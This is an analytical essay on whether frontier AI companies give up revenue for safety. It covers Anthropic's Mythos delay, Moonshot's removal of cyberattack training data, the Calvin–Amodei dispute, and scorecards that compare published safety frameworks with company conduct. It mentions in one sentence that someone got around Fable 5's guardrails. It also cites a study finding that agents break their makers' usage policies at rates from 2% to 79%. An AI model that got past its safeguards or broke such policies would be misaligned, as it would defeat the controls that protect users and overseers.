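Anthropic had its first Mythos-class models in February 2026 but did not make them generally available until June, when it had stronger safeguards against cyberattacks. In the meantime, it gave access only to a few partners that worked on defending against such attacks. Amodei wrote that Anthropic "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead."

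Anthropic has not published a figure for the lost revenue, but it can be roughly estimated. Mowshowitz reports that revenue grew by 45% in the third quarter, which implies about $11.6 billion in the second. If a general release would have raised sales by 5%, each month of delay cost about $190 million at the second quarter's rate, or roughly $770 million over four months. This assumes that Anthropic had enough computing capacity to serve the extra demand, and Thompson notes that the whole industry is short of capacity. If Anthropic's computers were already fully used, selling Mythos widely would mostly have displaced sales of older models, and the company lost much less revenue by waiting.

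The delay also brought publicity. Thompson sympathises with cynics who regard Anthropic's warnings as marketing, because the company announced that Mythos Preview was too dangerous for the public and two months later released Fable, a version with guardrails. He still finds it plausible that the caution was justified. Masnick (2026), who writes for Techdirt, thought the truth probably lay between hype and appropriate caution, after hearing from people in the industry that the tool was useful but "not magical". Although the delay kept Anthropic from selling the model to the public, it also protected part of the company's lead, because rivals cannot distil a model they cannot query.

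The choice of partners is the best evidence that safety mattered. Anthropic chose organisations that could use Mythos to find and patch holes in software before attackers had similar tools. A company merely short of computers would normally give access to whoever paid most, and one that wanted publicity would have liked famous customers in every industry. The precaution could work only for a limited time, since by October Anthropic said that a Chinese model, GLM-5.3, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws.

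The revenue that Anthropic lost right after the June release should not count as a sacrifice, because the loss followed from a government order that the company had to obey. After somebody found a way around Fable 5's guardrails, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, and Anthropic responded by shutting off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone. The company opposed the order, arguing that the bypass had revealed only minor, known flaws.

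Amodei has claimed that Anthropic made a similar sacrifice earlier. He said on a podcast that the company had an early version of Claude in 2022, before ChatGPT, and held it back for fear of starting an arms race, according to Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT*. The cost was enormous in hindsight. But how strongly the decision signals Anthropic's priorities depends on the cost the company expected at the time, and few people in 2022 predicted how lucrative chatbots would become.

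### Moonshot's missing training data

In October 2026 the Chinese developer Moonshot reduced a model's hacking ability instead of turning away customers. It removed material about cyberattacks from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The previous model had scored 33%, so the new one kept 83% of the improvement it would otherwise have made, although its failure rate doubled.

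Moonshot had a practical reason to intervene during training because it planned to publish the model's weights, and its filters would not apply to copies that other people ran. Gaps in the model's knowledge are harder to remove than filters, though a determined attacker could train the model on the missing material.

Moonshot probably gave up little revenue. Some security firms may prefer a model that is better at hacking, but Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) reports that Kimi led the open-weight models on one independent index in early December. Moonshot also gained an argument to offer foreign customers and governments that are nervous about Chinese AI. The removal is only modest evidence of concern about misuse, because a model that still scores 81% can do a lot of damage.

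### Terms that protect the business

Developers impose some restrictions to protect sales, giving up revenue from a few customers to avoid losing many more. Anthropic's commercial terms forbid customers from reselling Claude without permission or using it to train competing models, and OpenAI's terms forbid using its output to train competing models.

These terms ban training a model only if it competes with the developer, although a ban on training could also have a safety rationale, since a copy may acquire the original's abilities without its safeguards. A customer may not train a harmless rival chatbot, but the ban does not cover a dangerous tool that competes with nothing, though the usage policy may. The developer can also waive the resale ban by approving the seller, as Anthropic has done with Amazon.

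Anthropic's treatment of Windsurf, a coding tool, is an even clearer case. In 2025, amid reports that OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf, Anthropic cut off the tool's access to its best models. An interviewer raised this with Amodei that July (transcript in The Singju Post, 2025). Only Windsurf's likely owner had changed, and the programmers who used it were no more dangerous than before.

An outsider can distinguish safety restrictions from commercial ones by comparing the customers a rule excludes with the people who could do the harm. A safety rule should exclude dangerous users, including those who pose no threat to the business, while a commercial rule should exclude even harmless rivals. A rule is probably about safety if customers can get an exception by proving a legitimate need, and about revenue if they only have to pay. An outsider can also ask what would end the restriction. Better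 safeguards ended the Mythos delay, but no safeguard would persuade a developer to let its competitors train on its output.

The last column of the table is a rough guess at how many times more likely a developer is to adopt each restriction if its top priority is preventing misuse rather than revenue.

| Restriction | What the developer gave up | Business benefit | What the benefit leaves unexplained | Times likelier |
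|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's ban on Chinese-controlled companies | Perhaps hundreds of millions of dollars | Less distillation, favour in Washington | Why it covers companies that do not build AI | 1.5 |
| Anthropic's biology filters | Some scientific customers | Protection from a ruinous scandal | Why rivals with the same exposure filter less | 2 |
| The Mythos delay | Up to several months' lead | Publicity, saved computing capacity | Why cyber defenders got access first | 2 |
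| Moonshot's removal of training data | 9.5 points on a hacking test | Acceptance abroad | Very little | 1.3 |
| Bans on training rival models | A few customers | Protection from cheaper copies | Nothing | 1 |

Multiplying the figures for Anthropic's three decisions gives 6, which would take a reader from even odds to 86%. That is too high, because wanting a reputation for caution could explain all three. A combined factor of 3, which gives 75%, is more reasonable. This supports only the narrow claim that Anthropic will accept a moderate loss of sales to make misuse of its models less likely. A company could do that and still build more powerful models as fast as it can.

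### Calvin's nine items and Amodei's nine

That larger worry led to a public argument in October 2026, after Politico published a draft AI bill that Anthropic was circulating in Congress. Safety advocates thought the bill was too weak. On 19 October Nathan Calvin of Encode wrote that Anthropic's response was "still not really engaging with the heart" of the issue, and listed nine things that made him wonder what kind of company it was. Amodei replied to him two days later. The table is based on Mowshowitz, who published Calvin's list and summarised Amodei's reply.

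| Calvin's items | Amodei's answer |
|---|---|
| 1. A team designing Anthropic's own chips<br>2. Deals for $500 billion of computing power<br>3. Claude "leads" 26% of AI development tasks<br>4. Massive use of computing power to speed up AI research | Ordinary business that predates his September call to slow down |
| 5. Version 3.0 of the Responsible Scaling Policy, without the promise to pause<br>6. A weaker compliance framework | Necessary for flexibility |
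| 7. A letter telling Congress that hacking incidents were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration, which Anthropic later walked back<br>8. The comment "you can't do safety from second place"<br>9. The draft bill | Could have been handled better; he takes responsibility |

Before answering Calvin's items, Amodei listed nine decisions from the past year that he said had helped safety at a commercial cost. Three were the Chinese sales ban, the biology filters and the Mythos delay. The others were Anthropic's support for SB 53, a policy essay, the Pentagon dispute, support for export controls, long safety reports, and a contribution of 5% of the company's stock to a public benefit fund. He wrote that these "far outweigh" Calvin's items.

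He also remarked that critics could suggest an ulterior motive for every one of his decisions. He is right that such motives are easy to invent, as the business benefits above show, but a defender can just as easily invent a noble motive for Calvin's items. On Amodei's theory of a "race to the top", for example, even the $500 billion of computing power serves safety, because it keeps Anthropic at the frontier. If a motive could explain any decision, no decision is evidence for it, whether a critic or a defender proposes it.

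The race to the top also weakens the claim of sacrifice. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes the aim as building carefully while succeeding commercially, so that companies compete on safety. Fortune headed part of a profile of Anthropic "Safety leads to sales". Caution that attracts customers is partly an investment, and rivals have little reason to copy caution that only loses them. Amodei could reply that caution loses money at first and makes money later. That is coherent, but it means the early loss overstates the sacrifice.

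Mowshowitz gives Amodei considerable credit. He agrees that the nine decisions were expensive and sees no nefarious scheme behind any of them, though he thinks other legitimate considerations forced several of them. In his view, a company can be the best available and still not be good enough, and whether Anthropic is good enough depends on how hard safety is. If safety mainly requires competence and concern, Anthropic could probably fix its faults, but if it is much harder than that, he thinks the outlook is grim for everyone.

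Mowshowitz is harsher about Anthropic's draft bill, which would have required the government to persuade a court before blocking a dangerous model. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he argues that the government should be able to take a model down before arguing the case, because some AI disasters cannot be undone. He wrote that Anthropic's choice "looks like choosing to prioritize their business interests". He was responding to Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, who had said that such a power needs protection against abuse, but that the bar must not be so high that nobody ever uses it. Congressional staff had wanted to see a text, but Anthropic chose the terms, so the bill is one of the most informative items on Calvin's list.

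Five days after Amodei's post, Anthropic filed for its share sale, and Mowshowitz thought the filing played down the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. The company gave investors and safety advocates each the emphasis more likely to reassure them. But Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) tells investors that the company is legally required to balance their financial interests against the public benefit. It also gives the founders' company 50.1% of the votes on most matters. Amodei therefore has less excuse than most chief executives for not giving up revenue, because he has more freedom to do so.

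### What duelling lists can prove

Each man picked the items that suited his argument. Suppose a company makes 100 important decisions in a year, of which 15 sacrifice revenue for safety and 85 serve the business. A defender can easily list nine of the first kind, and a critic nine of the second. If the numbers were reversed, both could still do it, and their lists might be the same. The two lists therefore show only that the company made at least nine decisions of each kind.

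The items on the two lists also shouldn't count equally. The Pentagon dispute probably cost Anthropic more than several of Amodei's other examples combined, and using AI to speed up AI research may affect catastrophic risk more than everything else on either list. Amodei was mostly addressing whether Anthropic makes sacrifices, while Calvin was asking where the company as a whole is heading, so both could be right.

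Several items give little support to the argument of the man who listed them. Calvin's first four are things almost any leading AI company would do, so they are weak evidence of what distinguishes Anthropic, though good evidence that it is racing. Of Amodei's nine, an essay requires almost no sacrifice, and export controls hurt Chinese competitors. The stock contribution is expensive, but generosity is a poor guide to whether a company would delay a model. Amodei also left out safety measures that Anthropic considered and rejected as too expensive. Those would be better evidence than anything on his list, but outsiders cannot see them.

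It would be fairer to choose the sample before anyone looked at the results. For example, a critic and a defender could agree to examine every major model release in a year and record whether Anthropic delayed it, what any delay cost and who else benefited.

So8res (2026), in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, instead asks whether the company acts as its leaders' beliefs require. If the leaders think superintelligence might destroy humanity but they cannot stop the race, So8res argues, they have a responsibility to do everything in their power to change those circumstances. A company could pass Amodei's test by making nine real sacrifices and still fail this one. The standard is demanding, but it avoids the problem of choosing examples because the leaders' own statements define it.

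### The "revealed strategy" essay

In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, CA23 (2026) tries to infer Anthropic's whole plan from its behaviour and describes a "revealed strategy" with three stages. In this account, Anthropic first races to build the most capable AI it thinks it can control. It then pauses and uses its lead to do alignment research. Finally, it completes an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, and gambles on a "pivotal act", a single decisive step that would make the world safe from other dangerous AI.

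The second stage is called "burning the lead". Alexander (2026) explains in *Against SURA* that if nobody can stop the race, a careful company six months ahead has six months to make its AI safe before a careless one catches up. It should use that time as late as possible, when very advanced AI can help with the research. Alexander considers this dangerous but defends it as a backup in case a global pause proves impossible.

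CA23 gives several arguments for the strategy, including that commercial success brings political influence and that Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices. But CA23 expects Anthropic to have less than a month of lead time to use up. If so, the second stage would be too short to accomplish much, and the first stage would have increased the danger for little benefit.

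This is a serious criticism of a plan, but it infers too much from conduct, because past choices can reveal only the first stage, and a company that simply wanted to grow would have raced too. The Mythos delay counts somewhat against the theory, because a company saving its lead for alignment research would have been reluctant to spend months of it on cyber safeguards. The halt to new releases that Amodei announced the day after the essay appeared looks more like the second stage, but Anthropic was waiting for better filters against misuse and had not said that its models were near the limit of what it could control. The theory will be properly tested if Anthropic reaches that limit with a rival close behind. Under CA23's account, it would pause and use up whatever lead it has, while a company that puts revenue first would keep going.

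## How well published policies predict conduct

Scoring every company on the same questions avoids some of the cherry-picking in Calvin's and Amodei's lists. Several groups have built scorecards that cover between nine and sixteen companies. Anyone who infers a company's priorities from its policy assumes that what the company writes is related to what it does, and the scorecard results bear on that assumption.

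### Scoring the frameworks

One team of researchers graded the safety frameworks that twelve companies had published as promised under the Seoul commitments, using the versions current in 2025. The team's 65 criteria come from risk management in older dangerous industries, such as aviation and nuclear power. They cover four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, measuring them against a stated tolerance, reducing them, and governance. A framework scores 0% on a criterion it never mentions and 100% if it meets the highest possible standard. Vague wording loses marks, so "we may consider" scores lower than "we will".

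The median score was 18%. Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, and Cohere lowest, with 8%. OpenAI scored 33%, Google DeepMind 20%, and xAI 16%. The researchers deliberately set a high standard and thought low scores might be natural in such a young field. To see how much better companies could already do, they combined the best score any company had earned on each criterion into a hypothetical framework, which scored 54%.

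The 54% combines promises written down by different companies, so it doesn't show that one company could keep them all. Suppose one company scores 80% on audits and 0% on security, and another does the reverse. Each averages 40% and the combined ceiling is 80%, though neither has tried to do both. Companies outside the leading five earned the top mark on 16 of the 65 criteria. The researchers suggest that these companies may face less pressure to carry out their promises, which would make ambitious ones easier to publish. If so, a strict policy sometimes indicates that the company doesn't expect to have to follow it.

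Nine of the twelve frameworks scored 0% on finding risks that no one has listed yet, and the other three scored at most 10%. OpenAI had done better in its first framework, in 2023, where it promised a dedicated workstream for new kinds of risk and admitted that its list of risks was almost certainly incomplete.

Companies also rarely explained their exclusions. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and the Emirati company G42 scored above 10% for explaining why they had left a risk out. OpenAI and Meta publish criteria for choosing risks but do not say which criterion each excluded risk fails, so when OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion, outsiders had to guess which one it had failed.

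Two companies revised their frameworks during the study. xAI replaced a promise to notify law enforcement "immediately" with "we may notify". Google DeepMind had said it would update a model's safety case as its understanding of threats changed, but now said it might do so if monitoring made this necessary. The researchers lowered both companies' marks but acknowledged that the changes might be innocent. A company may discover that a promise was badly designed, or improve its practice while simplifying its text. Outsiders cannot tell whether a company has adapted its policy or weakened it unless a change log gives the reasons.

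A change log does not always show whether a company learned something or backed down. Anthropic explained at length why it dropped its promise to pause, and informed readers still disagree about which it did. A policy can also predict conduct only for as long as the company keeps it. Anthropic's top score was for version 2.2 of its policy, which contained the promise to pause and lasted only nine months.

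### The White House commitments

In 2023 and 2024, sixteen companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) looks for evidence that the companies kept them. It divides the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. It accepts only material the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024, which rules out leaks and journalism.

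Two researchers independently scored each of the 480 combinations of company and indicator, and the whole team discussed any disagreements. The two agreed 76% of the time, compared with about half the time if both had guessed at random. Much of the disagreement came from the vague wording of the commitments.

The average company scored 53%. OpenAI did best with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Apple, which had signed almost a year after most of the others, scored 13%. The averages differed widely between commitments:

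| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Mark or trace AI-generated audio and images | 92% |
| Report publicly on models' abilities, limits and safety | 64% |
| Do research on risks to society | 55% |
| Share safety information with companies and governments | 53% |
| Test models by simulating misuse and attacks | 35% |
| Help to address society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
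| Protect model weights from theft | 17% or 23% |

The paper gives two figures for the last commitment because its text lists Palantir among the companies that scored zero, while its table gives Palantir full marks.

The score for marking content is high partly because companies that made no audio or image models passed automatically. The eight that did make them still averaged 84%. In public reporting, all sixteen companies described what their models could do, which also serves as advertising, but only five reported safety evaluations. This is what we would expect if companies keep a promise more readily when doing so helps sell the product.

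The low score for protecting weights is harder to interpret because Wang and colleagues counted missing evidence as a zero, and a company may have good reason not to describe its defences to potential thieves. Elsewhere the scoring was generous. Meta received the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The study therefore measures how much evidence of good conduct companies publish, which is only loosely related to how well they behave.

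Sixteen companies signed nearly identical commitments, yet their scores ranged from 13% to 83%, so the wording cannot explain the difference. The type of company may explain some of it. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74% and the other ten averaged 41%, but some of those ten hardly develop models, and several commitments made little sense for them.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, which criticised xAI's thresholds, grades companies' texts and conduct together. For the Summer 2026 edition, seven experts reviewed evidence on nine companies, covering 37 indicators in six domains, along with answers to a company survey. Each expert chose how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averaged their grades.

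Anthropic received a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C. Meta received a D+, the Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each received a D-, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. These grades are less precise than they look. OpenAI's score of 2.28 was 0.02 short of a C+, and one passage of the Index gives it a C+. If five reviewers graded a domain and two of them had raised OpenAI's grade there by one step, its overall score would have reached 2.30, enough for a C+.

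A main finding is that "safety rhetoric outpaces revealed behavior" at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI. Reviewers contrasted public statements by Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, with Google's lack of cooperation on safety legislation. They criticised OpenAI for opposing SB 53 and for changing its position on an Illinois bill within a month. They also contrasted Elon Musk's personal support for SB 1047 with xAI's near silence on policy.

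The Index concludes that stated commitments are "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice". That may be true, but these examples mostly compare what leaders say with how their companies lobby. A company could oppose every safety bill and still fully follow its own framework. Lobbying is good evidence of whether a company wants outsiders to be able to enforce its promises, but weaker evidence of whether it keeps them.

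The institute acknowledges that it relies mainly on public information, that it cannot verify what companies say about themselves, and that its grades depend on the backgrounds of a small panel. It also has a point of view. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) quotes its chair, Max Tegmark, saying AI companies "are sprinting toward a cliff". Two of the ten indicators for information sharing are whether a company answered the institute's own survey and whether it endorsed a statement calling for a ban, for now, on developing superintelligence. One of the seven reviewers, Sneha Revanur, founded Encode, whose general counsel is Nathan Calvin. None of this makes the grades wrong, but a panel with different views about superintelligence might have graded differently.

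The Index is also less independent of the framework study than it appears. The study builds on ratings by the nonprofit SaferAI, and the Index uses SaferAI's indicators and evidence to grade frameworks. Both put Anthropic and OpenAI on top, but this agreement is weaker evidence than two independent assessments would provide, though somewhat stronger than one alone. SaferAI also helped write G42's framework, which finished third in the study.

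### How disclosure distorts the comparison

Companies that publish a lot do well on scorecards, because undisclosed work is usually scored as if it hadn't been done. If two companies protect their model weights equally well but only one describes how, the other gets no credit under Wang and colleagues' method.

Critics who look for broken promises create the opposite bias. Suppose one company publishes 200 specific promises and breaks 5% of them, while another publishes 10 and breaks 20%. A critic can list ten failures at the first and only two at the second, although the second is four times as likely to break any given promise. Much of the evidence against Anthropic and xAI has this bias, because it comes from redlines and test scores that those companies published.

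Mistral and DeepSeek largely escape this kind of scrutiny because, according to the Index, neither has published a safety framework. The lack of a framework is better evidence about Mistral than about DeepSeek, because Mistral broke a promise it made by signing the Seoul commitments, which DeepSeek did not sign. The institute adds that Chinese companies face binding national rules and influence policy through different channels, which may partly explain why they make so few voluntary commitments.

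A reader can correct for some of this by treating a missing framework as the broadest exclusion. Otherwise, a company could look better to people who study exclusions by deleting its policy.

### Do stricter texts go with stricter conduct?

The published scores allow a rough check. The table's first column of figures comes from the framework study, the second from Wang and colleagues, and the last two from the Index.

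| Company | Framework text | White House commitments | Index grade for frameworks | Index grade for current harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 80% | B- | B- |
| OpenAI | 33% | 83% | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind (Google for the White House score) | 20% | 77% | C | C |
| Meta | 21% | 67% | C- | D- |
| xAI | 16% | Did not sign | D | F |
| Z.ai | No framework | Did not sign | D- | C- |
| Alibaba Cloud | No framework | Did not sign | D- | C- |
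| DeepSeek | No framework | Did not sign | F | D- |
| Mistral | No framework | Did not sign | F | F |

Eight companies appear in both the framework study and Wang and colleagues' study: the first four in the table, plus Amazon, Microsoft, Nvidia and Cohere. Their two scores have a correlation of about 0.85, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. This doesn't show that policies predict conduct, because the conduct mostly came first. The White House evidence ends in December 2024, while the framework scores are for texts current in 2025. Both scores also reward companies for publishing a lot, which is easier for large developers because they have more staff to write documents.

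Among the five companies in the Index that have frameworks, those with better frameworks never have worse grades for current harms. Chance alone would produce an ordering this consistent about once in 60 tries. A more serious problem than chance is that the same panel graded both frameworks and current harms, so a reviewer who admires a company's framework may grade its current harms more leniently. The harms domain also covers matters such as privacy and military use, which safety frameworks mostly leave out. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, which have no frameworks, received better grades for current harms than Meta and xAI, which have them.

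The Index comes closest to comparing policy with conduct in its section on whistleblowing, where it assesses the quality of each company's policy separately from the company's record. Reviewers found that the record did not match the policy at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba. Meta's policy scored reasonably well, but the company had enforced an agreement that barred a former employee from criticising it. Reviewers knew of no incidents at some companies that had no policy. That could mean those companies treat critics well, or that nobody there has dared to speak.

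None of these comparisons shows that a stricter policy predicts stricter conduct, and no study seems to have tested this properly. The framework study leaves the question to future research. *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains that outside assessments of compliance are still limited because most frameworks are recent, public information is scarce, and standardised external audits do not exist. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) similarly notes that it is often unclear whether companies follow their frameworks.

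### The data a proper test would need

Researchers would first have to break each framework into separate promises, with the dates and conditions that apply to each. *How Well Do Models Follow Their Constitutions?* did something similar for the documents that describe how models should behave, dividing Anthropic's into 205 testable statements and OpenAI's into 197.

Testing how well policies predict conduct would require a record of every time a promise applied, including the times the company kept it without publicizing it. The nearest thing to such a record is Watchtower, a tracker run by the Midas Project. Gallagher uses it in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* to argue that companies tend not to keep commitments that conflict with releasing a model.

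One of Gallagher's examples concerns Deep Think, a reasoning mode of Google's Gemini 3. In February 2026 Google released an update that scored 84.6% on a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework calls for new evaluations after "a material increase in performance". A spokesperson said the existing evaluations applied because Deep Think ran on the older model, and later added that Google had run further tests. A week later Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. The Midas Project took this as a sign that the update had been running on a new model.

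Cases like this are useful, but a list of suspected violations cannot give a rate of violation.

The researchers would also have to judge every company by the same standard of conduct. If they counted only broken promises, the companies with the strictest policies would look the worst, because a company that sets no limit on dishonesty has none to break. Better measures would include how long a company tested a model before using it internally, or how much an attacker must spend to defeat its safeguards. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes how independent testers have begun to collect figures on attackers' spending.

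Tests of models alone would not be enough to show whether a company follows its policies. *Frontier agents don’t comply with standards, even when instructed to* reports how often 16 models did things that their makers' usage policies forbid. The rates ran from 2% for Anthropic's Opus 4.8 to 79% for xAI's Grok 4.3. These rates measure the models' behavior, and a model can break its maker's rules because training it is difficult, even if the company's managers followed every procedure they had promised to follow.

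Researchers would learn most from occasions when the safer choice was expensive, because only those can produce costly signals. If companies with strict policies made the safer choice on 80% of those occasions and companies with loose policies on 60%, researchers would need about 80 occasions in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. They would need more if most of the cases came from a few companies, because the same managers tend to make similar decisions. About a dozen frameworks exist, so collecting that many cases could take years.

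Companies hold most of the missing information, so audits are the most likely source of it. Anthropic and G42 have both committed to outside reviews of whether they follow their frameworks, and the Future of Life Institute reports that an Illinois law, SB 315, requires independent audits. But Anthropic's 2025 commitment covered only whether it had followed its procedures, not whether they worked. Gallagher points out that an auditor would probably find that Anthropic had followed its compliance framework, because in her view Anthropic designed that document to be easy to satisfy. An audit could therefore give researchers the record of conduct they lack only if the auditor also reported what the company did where its policy required nothing.
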